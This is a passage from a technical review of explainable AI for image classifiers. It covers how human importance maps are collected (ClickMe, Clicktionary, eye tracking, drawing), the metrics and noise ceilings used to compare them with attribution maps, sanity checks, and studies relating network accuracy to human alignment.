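A generated counterfactual can show how a cue would have to change for the classifier to give a different label, which no attribution map or anchor can do. But the changes reflect both what the classifier responds to and what the generator has learned about the world. Suppose a classifier uses only the beak, and the generator was trained mostly on images of geese on grass. When steered towards "goose", the generator may change the beak and also turn the pond in the original image into a lawn, and a viewer will conclude that the classifier uses the lawn. Luu and colleagues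 warn about needless details of this kind. A simple check is to restore the pond, keep the new beak and run the classifier again.

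## How people's essential cues are recorded

To compare these explanations with the cues people regard as essential, researchers usually make a human importance map, which scores each part of an image by how often people marked it, revealed it or looked at it. The map depends heavily on the task people are given. The same person might reveal a duck's bill in a guessing game, outline the whole bird when asked what matters, and look mostly at the middle of the picture while naming the bird.

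### Revealing an object to a partner

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, an online game for two people. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, and the other, the student, sees a blank canvas. The teacher clicks on the photograph and drags the mouse to uncover patches of 18 by 18 pixels on the student's canvas until the student types the right name. Pairs that need fewer patches get better scores. Once the teacher has started, new patches keep appearing, and each has to overlap or adjoin the last, so teachers can't scatter them. The players swap roles after every round. A pixel's importance is the number of patches that covered it, averaged across all pairs. In a photograph of a pair of glasses, the frame was more important than the lenses.

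The student starts with a blank canvas, so every round that ends in a correct name yields a set of regions that was sufficient for one person. As with an anchor, it need not be the only such set. Once the student recognises a duck from its head, the round ends and the body stays hidden. The rule about neighbouring patches also distorts the set, because a teacher who wants to show the bill and then the feet has to uncover some of the belly in between.

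The student also only has to give the everyday name, such as "dog" for a photograph that ImageNet labels "border collie". The human importance map therefore shows cues for "dog", while an attribution map for the same photograph explains the label "border collie".

Clicktionary was hard to scale because two players had to be online at the same time. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a convolutional network to make a new game, ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its label above it and paints the parts that are most informative for recognising the object. The network receives only the painted parts, with each patch of 14 by 14 pixels enlarged to 21 by 21. The round ends when the right label is among the network's top five labels, or after seven seconds, and a faster success earns more points. In less than eight months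 of 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. That is an average of 2.4 maps per photograph, so the human importance map for any one picture comes from very few people.

The network succeeded in only about half of the rounds, and Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from the others too, so a ClickMe map doesn't guarantee that the painted parts were enough for anyone to recognize the object. To test whether such parts help people, they showed 120 participants partly hidden pictures for 400 milliseconds each and asked whether each showed an animal. Accuracy peaked when 40 percent of the ClickMe features were visible, which was 6 percent of the picture's pixels. For participants who saw regions that draw attention in free viewing, accuracy peaked only when the whole picture was visible. This is good evidence that ClickMe finds useful regions, but the task was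 easy, and a feature that is enough to identify an animal, such as an eye, may not be enough to distinguish a merganser from other ducks.

Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that players learned to paint what helped the network instead of what would help a person. Players did not know how the network processed their marks. They played an average of 380 rounds in a game with 1,000 categories, too few to learn which marks worked best for each. The 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds (53.61 percent) than in the first (53.64 percent). On ten images used in both games, the ClickMe maps correlated with the Clicktionary maps at 0.59.

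The network could still influence the maps in another way, because it determined when painting stopped. If it recognised a truck from the cab alone, the player had no time to add the trailer, even if a person would consider both parts important.

The maps show that players consistently preferred certain parts. For animals, players nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, whose faces are not prominent. For vehicles and other objects, they favoured the front and distinctive parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits. ClickMe is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

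### Marking regions of a visible picture

A more direct procedure is to show people the whole picture and ask them to mark what matters by drawing a polygon or lasso around it. Each drawing records only whether a pixel was marked, so researchers must add up several people's drawings to get degrees of importance. A single person can indicate degrees of importance by ranking parts of the picture. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Müller and colleagues discuss, participants ranked the 50 segments of each picture by relevance to the label.

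The main bias of these procedures is that people select the whole object. Those who draw freely often trace its outline. An outline of a duck shows where the duck is but not which parts make it recognisable. An attribution map can match this outline by covering the duck evenly, without singling out the bill or the head.

People may also leave out a context cue that they do use. One lasso task that Müller and colleagues describe made this unavoidable by accepting marks only inside the object's outline. In a deblurring task, by contrast, participants start with a blurred picture that includes the context, and rub the places they need to see clearly to answer a question about it. The rubbed places are not sufficient by themselves, because the blurred surroundings may have supplied part of the answer. Clicktionary begins with a blank canvas to avoid this problem.

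### Tracking the eyes

Eye tracking works even when people don't know which parts of an image they use. A camera records each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one point. Researchers spread each fixation over a small area, roughly what a person sees sharply, and combine these areas into a map of where people looked.

People don't use everything they look at, and they can use things without looking at them directly. They grasp the general nature of a scene before moving their eyes. They look at faces and other striking things whether or not these matter to the label, and at places where a relevant object might have been but wasn't. They also tend to look at the centre of a picture, even when the relevant part is near the edge. Researchers can reduce this centre bias, but hardly remove it, by having people start by looking at a point outside the picture.

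In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recorded people's essential cues in two tasks, using 62 participants and 160 photographs from 20 categories, such as lions, lemons and umbrellas. In the first task, participants looked at a cross in the upper left of the screen, a photograph appeared on the right, and they named the object aloud as quickly as they could. In the second, they saw the same photographs with the correct labels and typed an explanation of why each label applied. They were to imagine explaining it to someone who did not know the category, such as a very young child.

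People looked around more widely when explaining than when naming. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that naming requires only enough information for a decision, whereas a good explanation covers everything relevant. Gaze during naming should therefore come closer to showing a sufficient cue, while gaze during explanation may take in many cues that are neither sufficient nor necessary by themselves.

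In each task, some participants focused on one part of the picture and others explored more of it. A participant's style of looking in one task did not predict their style in the other. When explaining, the explorers described more of what could be seen, and two computer vision experts rated their texts as better for teaching a beginner (4.4 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). The focused group's texts relied more on concepts related to the label. Readers who could not see the picture guessed the label correctly from 63 percent of the focused group's texts and 53 percent of the explorers'.

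Attribution maps for a standard network were most similar to the gaze of explorers who were explaining. Qi and colleagues take this to mean that the maps, like human explanations, include all the relevant features. A simpler possible explanation is that the attribution maps and the gaze maps are both spread out. Plain outlines of the object drawn by people matched the explorers' gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as RISE. Only a version of RISE corrected for the uneven coverage of its random masks matched it better than the outlines did. Much of the similarity may therefore come from simply covering the object.

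Two newer datasets record gaze for tasks other than naming everyday objects. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes webcam recordings of people answering questions about pictures. In its examples, gaze was spread out when the picture came before the question, and concentrated on the relevant regions when the question came first. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) presents eye-tracking data from experts reading cancer scans.

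### Gaze and drawing on the same pictures

Müller and colleagues tested how much the choice of procedure matters by having the same 25 people complete three rounds with the same 60 photographs. Twenty photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), 20 showed indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 showed landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). In the first round, participants pressed one of six keys to name the category while a camera tracked their eyes. In the second, they did the same but deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision, a method Müller and colleagues call gaze-pointing. In the third, they named the category and then drew a polygon around the relevant area.

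Müller and colleagues combined the data from all participants into one map for each task and picture. They compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network trained on scenes, using the highest-scoring 5 percent of each map. The table gives the share of one map's region that falls inside the other's. Two regions of this size placed at random would have an overlap of 0.05 on average.

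| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gaze-pointing and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

For objects, measured agreement between people and the network is noticeably higher when people draw the essential cues than when their eyes are tracked, although the people, the pictures and the network are the same. One reason is that participants also looked at boats near the lighthouses but marked only the lighthouse in their drawings. Grad-CAM made different errors. It mainly highlighted the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, while people preferred the more distinctive top, and it missed a lighthouse in snow entirely.

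For landscapes, the overlap between the drawings and Grad-CAM was close to chance. The differences in overlap between the three tasks were not statistically significant, but the drawings help explain the low figure for landscapes. Some participants outlined all the sand in a desert, while others outlined an arbitrary patch of it. Together, participants' drawings covered 60.5 percent of the average landscape and 73.7 percent of the average indoor scene, compared with 14.3 percent for objects. When participants collectively mark so much of an image, small chance differences between drawings determine which 5 percent of it scores highest.

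When Müller and colleagues correlated the complete maps instead of the top 5 percent, the effect of image type disappeared. Drawing correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.52 to 0.55 for all three image types, while the two gaze tasks correlated with it at 0.24 to 0.33. The advantage of drawing over gaze was therefore larger on this measure and held for landscapes too.

Müller and colleagues recommend drawing when the relevant area is unambiguous, and gaze when it isn't, because gaze maps vary less. The first recommendation is sound if the researcher wants the object's outline. The case for gaze is weaker. The two gaze tasks agreed fairly well on landscapes, but a shared habit of looking at the centre would also produce agreement, even if the centre didn't help people recognise the landscape.

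The design also has limits. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. There were also only six categories, so a glimpse of a person at a desk was enough to rule out most of them. Someone who had to tell an office from a computer shop would have needed to look at other things.

### How far people agree

Agreement is highest for the games, though the figures depend on how many people contributed to each map. The figures below are rank correlations, which are 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For Clicktionary, Linsley and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random groups and compared the groups' average maps. The correlations were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 in three experiments with 46, 14 and 12 people. When they compared the first two experiments on the ten images they shared, the correlation was only 0.55.

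In ClickMe, two players' maps of the same photograph, after blurring, had an average correlation of 0.58. Maps of two different photographs correlated at 0.18, so part of the agreement doesn't depend on what is in the picture. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.66 between groups of players, and notes that the average ClickMe map is biased towards the centre. Later studies use such figures as a noise ceiling, against which they judge how well a model agrees with people.

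*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), from the group behind ClickMe, calls the maps "highly consistent across individuals", which overstates an agreement of 0.58. People clearly share a sense of which parts matter, but one player's map only roughly matches another's.

Averaging can also hide differences in strategy. In Clicktionary, pairs that needed few patches produced maps with sharper peaks than pairs that needed many, and agreed more closely among themselves (0.94 against 0.89 in the first experiment). The average map combines both groups, so it may not show how either recognised the object.

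### What regions cannot express

All these procedures record where a cue is, but some essential cues have no particular location. A duck's bill has to be at the front of its head, but marks on the bill and the head don't show whether that arrangement matters. Müller and colleagues raise this problem for scenes, where two categories may differ in how the objects relate to one another rather than in which objects are present. An absence is even harder to mark. A stool differs from a chair in having no back, and an annotator has no region of the photograph to paint for the missing back.

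Shape is also difficult to record, for the same reason as with attribution maps. People may colour in the whole bird whether they recognise it by its silhouette or its plumage. Asking them to mark only the outline would help, but a patch 14 or 18 pixels wide covers both feathers inside the line and water outside it.

A map of regions also cannot show whether either of two parts is enough or both are needed. Suppose everyone in one group thinks that either the head or the body is enough to identify a duck, and half of them mark the head and half the body. Everyone in another group thinks that both are needed, and marks both. The average score for each part is 1/2 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the water scores 0 in both. Once the maps are scaled to the same maximum, or compared by rank, they are identical. Shapley values have the same ambiguity for the beak and the water, so even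 a perfect match between the human importance map and the attribution map would not show whether people and the classifier combine the parts in the same way.

Clicktionary collects some of the missing information, because it registers when a student recognises the object, but averaging the patches over pairs of players discards it. A record of which combinations of parts were visible at that moment, and which were visible just before, would be better evidence of which parts are enough for recognition than the finished map is.

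## Measures of agreement between an explanation and human judgement

Researchers use a number to measure how well an attribution map agrees with a human importance map of the same photograph. Several formulas produce such a number, and the choice of formula can change which of two explanations counts as closer to what people marked. In the formulas below, $M_i$ is the attribution score of pixel $i$, $H_i$ is its importance on the human map, $n$ is the number of pixels, and $\bar M$ and $\bar H$ are the averages of $M_i$ and $H_i$ over the picture.

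### Formulas for comparing maps

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)(H_i - \bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar H)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so $r$ can be used to compare attribution scores with mouse clicks despite their different units. But a few very high scores can dominate the result.

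Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. If no two pixels in a map have the same score, and $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the pixels' importance scores and ignores the size of the differences between them, which helps when a method's scores have no fixed scale. But in a photo of a bird, the order of the background pixels then counts as much as the order of the pixels on the bird, even if the background scores are all close to zero and their order is mostly noise.

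Intersection over union compares regions. The researcher keeps only the pixels above some threshold in each map, which leaves regions $M_t$ and $H_t$, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_t \cap H_t|}{|M_t \cup H_t|}$$

Intersection over union suits anchors, which have no scores to correlate. It ignores differences of importance inside the regions, and it gives zero both to a map that just misses the duck's head and to one that marks the far corner of the pond. It is also stricter than the overlap Müller and colleagues reported. If two regions of equal size share 53 percent of their area, their intersection over union is 0.36.

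The pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses a single pixel. If the map's highest score falls on the labelled object, or within 15 pixels of it, the map scores a hit:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

The pointing game scores only the highest point of a saliency map, so a map with one bright pixel on a duck's tail gets the same score as one that highlights the whole bird.

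Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, is for gaze data. If people's eyes rested at the points $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of the attribution scores,

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{M(p_j) - \bar M}{\sigma_M}$$

An NSS of 1 means that the scores at the points where people looked average one standard deviation above the map's mean. Chance level is 0, and there is no fixed upper limit. High scores in places where nobody looked reduce the NSS because they raise the mean and the standard deviation.

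Kullback–Leibler divergence treats both maps as probability distributions, after rescaling each so that it adds up to 1:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i H_i \log \frac{H_i}{M_i}$$

Identical maps have a divergence of 0, and higher values mean worse agreement. The divergence mainly penalizes omissions. If people marked a pixel and the attribution map gives it almost no weight, the ratio inside the logarithm is very large. If the map gives it exactly zero, the divergence is infinite, so software adds a tiny constant. Extra highlighting on the pond raises the divergence much less.

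Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, measured how much omissions affect each of these formulas. They set a quarter of the above-average pixels in maps of human gaze to zero and compared the damaged maps with the originals. Pearson's correlation fell 15 percent of the way from a perfect score to chance. The divergence went 122 percent of the way, so by that measure the damaged maps scored worse than a uniform grey one.

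### A nine-cell example

Suppose we divide a duck photograph into nine cells. The top row shows the bill, the head and a patch of sky, the middle row shows the breast, the body and the tail, and the bottom row is water. The human map and two attribution maps each distribute 100 points:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 24 & 2\\ 12 & 16 & 8\\ 4 & 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad M_{\text{sharp}} = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 39 & 2\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 2 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} \quad M_{\text{spread}} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 15 & 5\\ 12 & 14 & 10\\ 18 & 6 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

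The sharp map concentrates on the bill and head. The spread map covers the whole bird, but its highest score is on the water at the lower left. To compute NSS, we can treat the human points as 100 fixations.

| Measure | Sharp map | Spread map | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.87 | 0.66 | sharp |
| Spearman | 0.20 | 0.75 | spread |
| IoU, top two cells | 1.00 | 0.33 | sharp |
| IoU, top six cells | 0.33 | 1.00 | spread |
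| Pointing game | hit | miss | sharp |
| NSS | 0.77 | 0.58 | sharp |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.19 | spread |

The sharp map scores poorly on Spearman's correlation because each background cell has 2 points, while the body, breast and tail have only 1 each. Nobody would notice this difference on a coloured heat map, but it ranks most of the bird last. The same three cells account for the map's high divergence. The spread map misses in the pointing game because the water has 2 points more than the bill. Changing the threshold reverses which map scores higher on intersection over union, so a result at a single threshold is weak evidence.

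Such reversals also happen with real maps. Bylinskii and colleagues compared how well one person's gaze and a blurred blob in the middle of the picture predict the gaze of 38 other people. The single person did better on Pearson's correlation (0.53 against 0.38) and NSS (1.65 against 0.92), but far worse on divergence (6.19 against 1.24), because one person does not look at large parts of the picture. When they ranked programs that predict gaze, Pearson's correlation, NSS and three other measures gave broadly similar orders, but divergence gave a different one.

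Attribution maps can show the same conflict. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola et al., 2026) compared recorded human gaze with the maps of three kinds of network. For Vision Mamba, which reads a picture as a sequence of patches, the maps overlapped almost completely with human gaze on natural images but had almost no linear correlation with it. This can happen when two maps both spread over most of a picture but peak in different places.

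Measures that rank explanation methods in the same order can still disagree on how much better one method is than another. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, reports that a new method for explaining models that answer questions about pictures beat earlier methods by 46 percent in rank correlation with human attention and by 71 percent in NSS.

The pointing game or a high threshold is reasonable for testing whether an explanation picks out the part that people value most, provided that the target is the part people marked and not the whole object. Divergence is better for testing whether the explanation omits anything people regard as essential.

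### The noise ceiling

People do not agree perfectly, so no explanation can match all of them. The noise ceiling corrects for this. Fel and colleagues took the rank correlation of 0.66 between halves of the ClickMe players, an average over 1,000 random splits, and divided each network's average correlation with the human maps by it:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{correlation between network and people}}{\text{correlation between halves of the people}}$$

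The best network they tested, DenseNet121, scored 38 percent, so its raw correlation was about 0.38 × 0.66 = 0.25. The score does not mean that the network uses 38 percent of the cues that people use, or that it matches people on 38 percent of the photographs.

The percentage also depends on which ceiling researchers choose. The same 0.25 would be 43 percent of the correlation between two single players, which Linsley and colleagues reported as 0.58. A split-half correlation is too low as an upper limit, because each half contains only half the people and is noisier than the average of everyone. A standard correction estimates the reliability of the full average as 2 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66) = 0.80. A noise-free map could then correlate with that average at up to √0.80, or 0.89, and the network's score would be 28 percent of that ceiling. The correction is only a rough guide for rank correlations,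 but it shows that the choice of ceiling matters as much as many differences between networks. Bylinskii and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing groups of increasing size, from 1 to 19 people, and extrapolating to an infinitely large group.

Any noise ceiling treats disagreement between people as error. If half of them recognise a duck by its head and half by its body, both groups may be right, but an explanation that perfectly matches one group's judgements will still get a mediocre score.

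### Control maps

A score also needs a baseline, because a map unrelated to the classifier can still partly agree with people. The simplest control is a map that is bright in the middle of every picture, where photographers tend to put the object. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), such a map had a rank correlation of 0.458 with the regions that people uncovered to answer questions about pictures. A general-purpose predictor of gaze, which also favours the centre, matched people better than networks trained to answer the questions did. After the researchers removed the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, one of those networks matched people better than the gaze predictor.

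Fel and colleagues used the average of the ClickMe maps as their control, which does not depend on what is in the photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this average did. The pointing game also needs a control, because always pointing at the centre scores 69.5 percent on one standard set of photographs, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 percent with one of the networks tested. On a set with more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scores only 27.7 percent.

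Researchers should make the average map from the same kind of human data as the maps they test against. *BubbleView* (2017) found a clear peak in the middle of average gaze maps, but none in maps of the places where people clicked to sharpen a blurred picture.

An edge map, the output of an edge detector, is a second useful control, because people's markings often follow outlines. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that edge maps looked strikingly similar to the output of some attribution methods, especially guided backpropagation. This method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network.

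"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. It replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the layer nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a faithful map should change. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

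The result for some other methods depended on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Spearman's correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once if they kept them. Human importance maps have no negative values, so researchers often discard the signs of attribution scores too, even though the signs were what had changed here. The type of correlation can also matter. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson's correlation than by rank correlation.

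Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, and a person might well accept that marking as an explanation.

A method that fails these tests may still be useful, because the result depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains little besides the object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object's outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because its maps singled out the relevant object for the trained networks but not for a random one. Even when a method passes, its maps can change with the weights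 and still be wrong about what the network uses.

In comparisons with people, a randomised network is most informative when its explanations are also compared with the human maps. If they match those maps as well as the trained network's explanations do, the agreement comes from the picture and the attribution method, and is not evidence of what the classifier learned.

### Deletion and insertion

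None of the formulas for comparing maps involves the classifier. Deletion and insertion tests, by contrast, involve no people. Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from the picture in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and record the classifier's score after each step. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order. If $x_{-\alpha}$ is the picture without the top fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels, and $x_{+\alpha}$ is the blurred picture with only that fraction restored, the two results are the areas under the curves:

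$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-\alpha})\,d\alpha, \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+\alpha})\,d\alpha$$

A good map has a low deletion value because removing the pixels it ranks highest soon destroys the evidence for the label. It has a high insertion value because restoring those pixels soon brings the label back. Deletion therefore measures the degree to which the pixels are necessary, and insertion measures the degree to which they are sufficient. Both values depend on what is used to fill in the missing pixels.

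In the nine-cell example, suppose the classifier outputs "duck" based only on whether the water at the lower left is visible. The spread map ranks that cell first, so removing it changes the label and restoring it brings the label back. The sharp map ranks the bill and head first, and removing or restoring them does not affect the label. The spread map therefore scores better on deletion and insertion, though it missed in the pointing game. If the classifier used only the bill, the sharp map would score better on both tests. The agreement scores would be the same in either case.

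A method can do well overall on mathematical measures even if it has failed the randomised-weights test. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on measures that included faithfulness and fit to the object. Guided backpropagation, which had failed that test, did best.

### Object outlines

Human importance maps are expensive to collect, so many researchers compare explanations with an outline or box around the object instead. This treats all parts of the object as equally important and counts context cues as errors. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. An explanation that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score for doing so.

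The researchers who introduced the pointing game ran into the same difficulty. When they asked for a sink, the map pointed at the tap. They list this as a failure and attribute it to taps and sinks often occurring together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was right about what the network used. Kares and colleagues note that critics object that such tests cannot distinguish an error in the map from an error in the model.

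An object's outline can still be a fair substitute for one narrow kind of human judgement, which is whether a map is well aligned with the object. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) asked people to judge this, and argues that overlap scores are a good proxy for their answers in clear cases. In less clear cases, the answers can also depend on how the map is drawn. However, people who think a map fits a duck well may still regard only the bill as essential.

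Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoid outlines by joining four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from the category in question and two from others. They then compute the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photographs:

$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on the right photographs}}{\text{positive attribution on the whole mosaic}}$$

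Each photograph keeps its background, so a map scores well for marking the pond in a duck photograph. The method assumes that the evidence for "duck" lies mostly in the duck photographs, which is false if another photograph also shows a pond. It also does not measure which parts people regard as essential.

### Why this label, and why not that one

A low score may also mean that the two maps are answers to different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* classifies these questions by reference frame (the label alone or in contrast to another label) and by granularity (a single category or a group of related ones).

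| | Single category | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| In contrast to another | Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | Why dog and not cat? |

Questions can also mix the levels, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" Fur texture may be a good answer to why a dog is a husky and not a Shih-tzu, but a poor answer to why it is a dog and not a cat.

The pointing-game experiments show how much the choice of task can affect a method's score. One of the methods tested has a contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence for "not an elephant" from the evidence for "elephant". With the same type of network, the contrastive version was better at pointing to the object, with 85.1 percent hits against 79.3 for the ordinary version. It was much worse at drawing a box around the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0 percent against 38.7. It usually highlighted only the most distinctive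 part of the object, as a contrastive method is designed to do.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes a separate deletion test for each of four kinds of question. For a contrast between the predicted label $A$ and a rival $B$, the test starts from a map of the evidence for $B$ rather than $A$. It blacks out the highest-scoring 10 percent of that map, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90, and computes the area under the curve of

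$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture after the removal. A high value is supposed to show that the map found what supports the rival. However, $A$ was ahead to begin with, so a map that marked an irrelevant patch of sky would also leave a large gap, at least in the early steps. A fairer version would subtract the gap that remains after removing regions at random.

For group questions, the tests average the changes in score over all the categories in a group. The methods scored higher on these tests than on those for single categories, and the paper concludes that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups. That may be true, but the scores can't be compared directly because each test uses a different formula.

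These tests measure faithfulness without human maps, but the distinction applies to people as well. ClickMe players see no rival label, so their maps are a suitable standard for "Why husky?" but not for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". Under that standard, a contrastive map would score worse for rightly leaving out what the two breeds share. It should instead be compared with people's answers to a contrastive question, such as which parts show that the dog is a husky and not a Shih-tzu. People can answer by marking or editing a photograph, though edited pictures need other measures, such as their distance from the original.

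## Studies that compare attribution maps with human importance maps

Linsley and colleagues made an early comparison in 2017, when they introduced the Clicktionary game. They found no correlation between the regions that players revealed and class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, even though they had chosen the settings that made the network's maps fit the human ones best. Later studies used other networks and other kinds of map, and most found some agreement. The amount of agreement depends partly on the networks and partly on how the researchers made and scored the maps.

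### Eighty-four networks and ClickMe

The usual starting point is the study by Fel and colleagues, who compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. Most were convolutional networks, ten were vision transformers, and some were trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. Fel and colleagues computed the input gradient for each network because this method works the same way on every network and has no settings to adjust. They scored each network's agreement with the ClickMe maps as a percentage of the noise ceiling.

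DenseNet121 agreed best with the human maps, scoring 38 percent. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that labelled 85.8 percent of photographs correctly, scored only 22 percent. Fel and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming less aligned with people as they become more accurate. However, this decline applies only to networks more accurate than DenseNet121, since BagNet33 also scored 22 percent and labelled just 63 percent of photographs correctly. Agreement was weak for all the networks, and only half of them scored higher than the average ClickMe map.

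Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps, which cover 200 different photographs. Networks that agreed better with the ClickMe maps also tended to agree better with the Clicktionary maps (a correlation of 0.77), so the result doesn't depend on the details of ClickMe.

Fel and colleagues report that people selected less context than the networks did and concentrated on animals' faces and on the functional parts of other objects, such as the spade of a shovel. They based this on example maps and did not measure how often each kind of part appeared. ClickMe's instructions may also have led players to leave out context. Someone who recognises a shovel partly from the heap of soil beside it would probably still paint only the spade.

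### How people and networks use the visible parts

Two observers can select the same region and still use it differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people the Clicktionary photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles. Each person saw only part of each object, in grey, on a background of scrambled noise. The visible part extended outwards from the most important pixel on the human map and covered between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels that players had marked. It stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, and people had about half a second to press a key for "animal" or "not animal".

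The networks received the same pictures. Fel and colleagues counted a network's answer as "animal" if its top label, out of 1,000, was an animal. They then plotted accuracy, relative to accuracy on the whole photographs, against how much of the picture was visible, and compared each network's curve with the human one.

Again, the more accurate networks tended to match people less well. A standard vision transformer needed more of the object to be visible than people did. BagNet33 matched people best, although it adds up evidence from small patches without using their arrangement, whereas people notice when an object's parts are in the wrong place. A network can evidently reproduce the human curve without recognising objects as people do, perhaps because patches of fur or metal are enough to tell animals from vehicles.

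The pictures may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. The networks had learned from whole colour photographs in ImageNet, which look very different from a grey fragment surrounded by noise. A network could rely on the same parts as people and still need to see more of them because the noise interferes.

Networks that agreed well with the Clicktionary maps were not reliably closer to people on this test, even though those maps had determined which parts were visible. The correlation between the two scores was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. For ClickMe, the correlation was 0.51. An attribution map that resembles the human one is therefore modest evidence, at best, that the network uses the highlighted parts as people do.

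### Whether gradients understate agreement

To conclude that accurate networks use different cues from people, one has to assume that the gradient reveals the cues of every network equally well. Suppose instead that a gradient map mixes the network's real evidence with random noise, and that a share $q$ of the variation in the map comes from the evidence. The correlation with people then shrinks to about

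$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{q}$$

If DenseNet121 and the ConvNeXt agreed with people equally well, the ConvNeXt's $q$ would have to be about a third of DenseNet121's ($(22/38)^2 \approx 0.34$) to produce their scores of 38 and 22 percent. That difference is large but not absurd for networks with such different designs.

Fel and colleagues tested the simplest version of this worry by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine speckle, and the trade-off remained. But shrinking does not correct a gradient that is wrong over a large area, for example because the evidence from the duck's whole head has saturated the score.

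In user tests reported in Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, attribution maps helped people find a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. The thesis leaves open whether this is because the networks do not reason as people do or because the maps reveal too little about them. It also links human-aligned explanations to robustness, especially in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. This link fits both explanations. The constraint may push a network towards the cues people use, but it also limits how steeply the score can change, which may give cleaner gradients.

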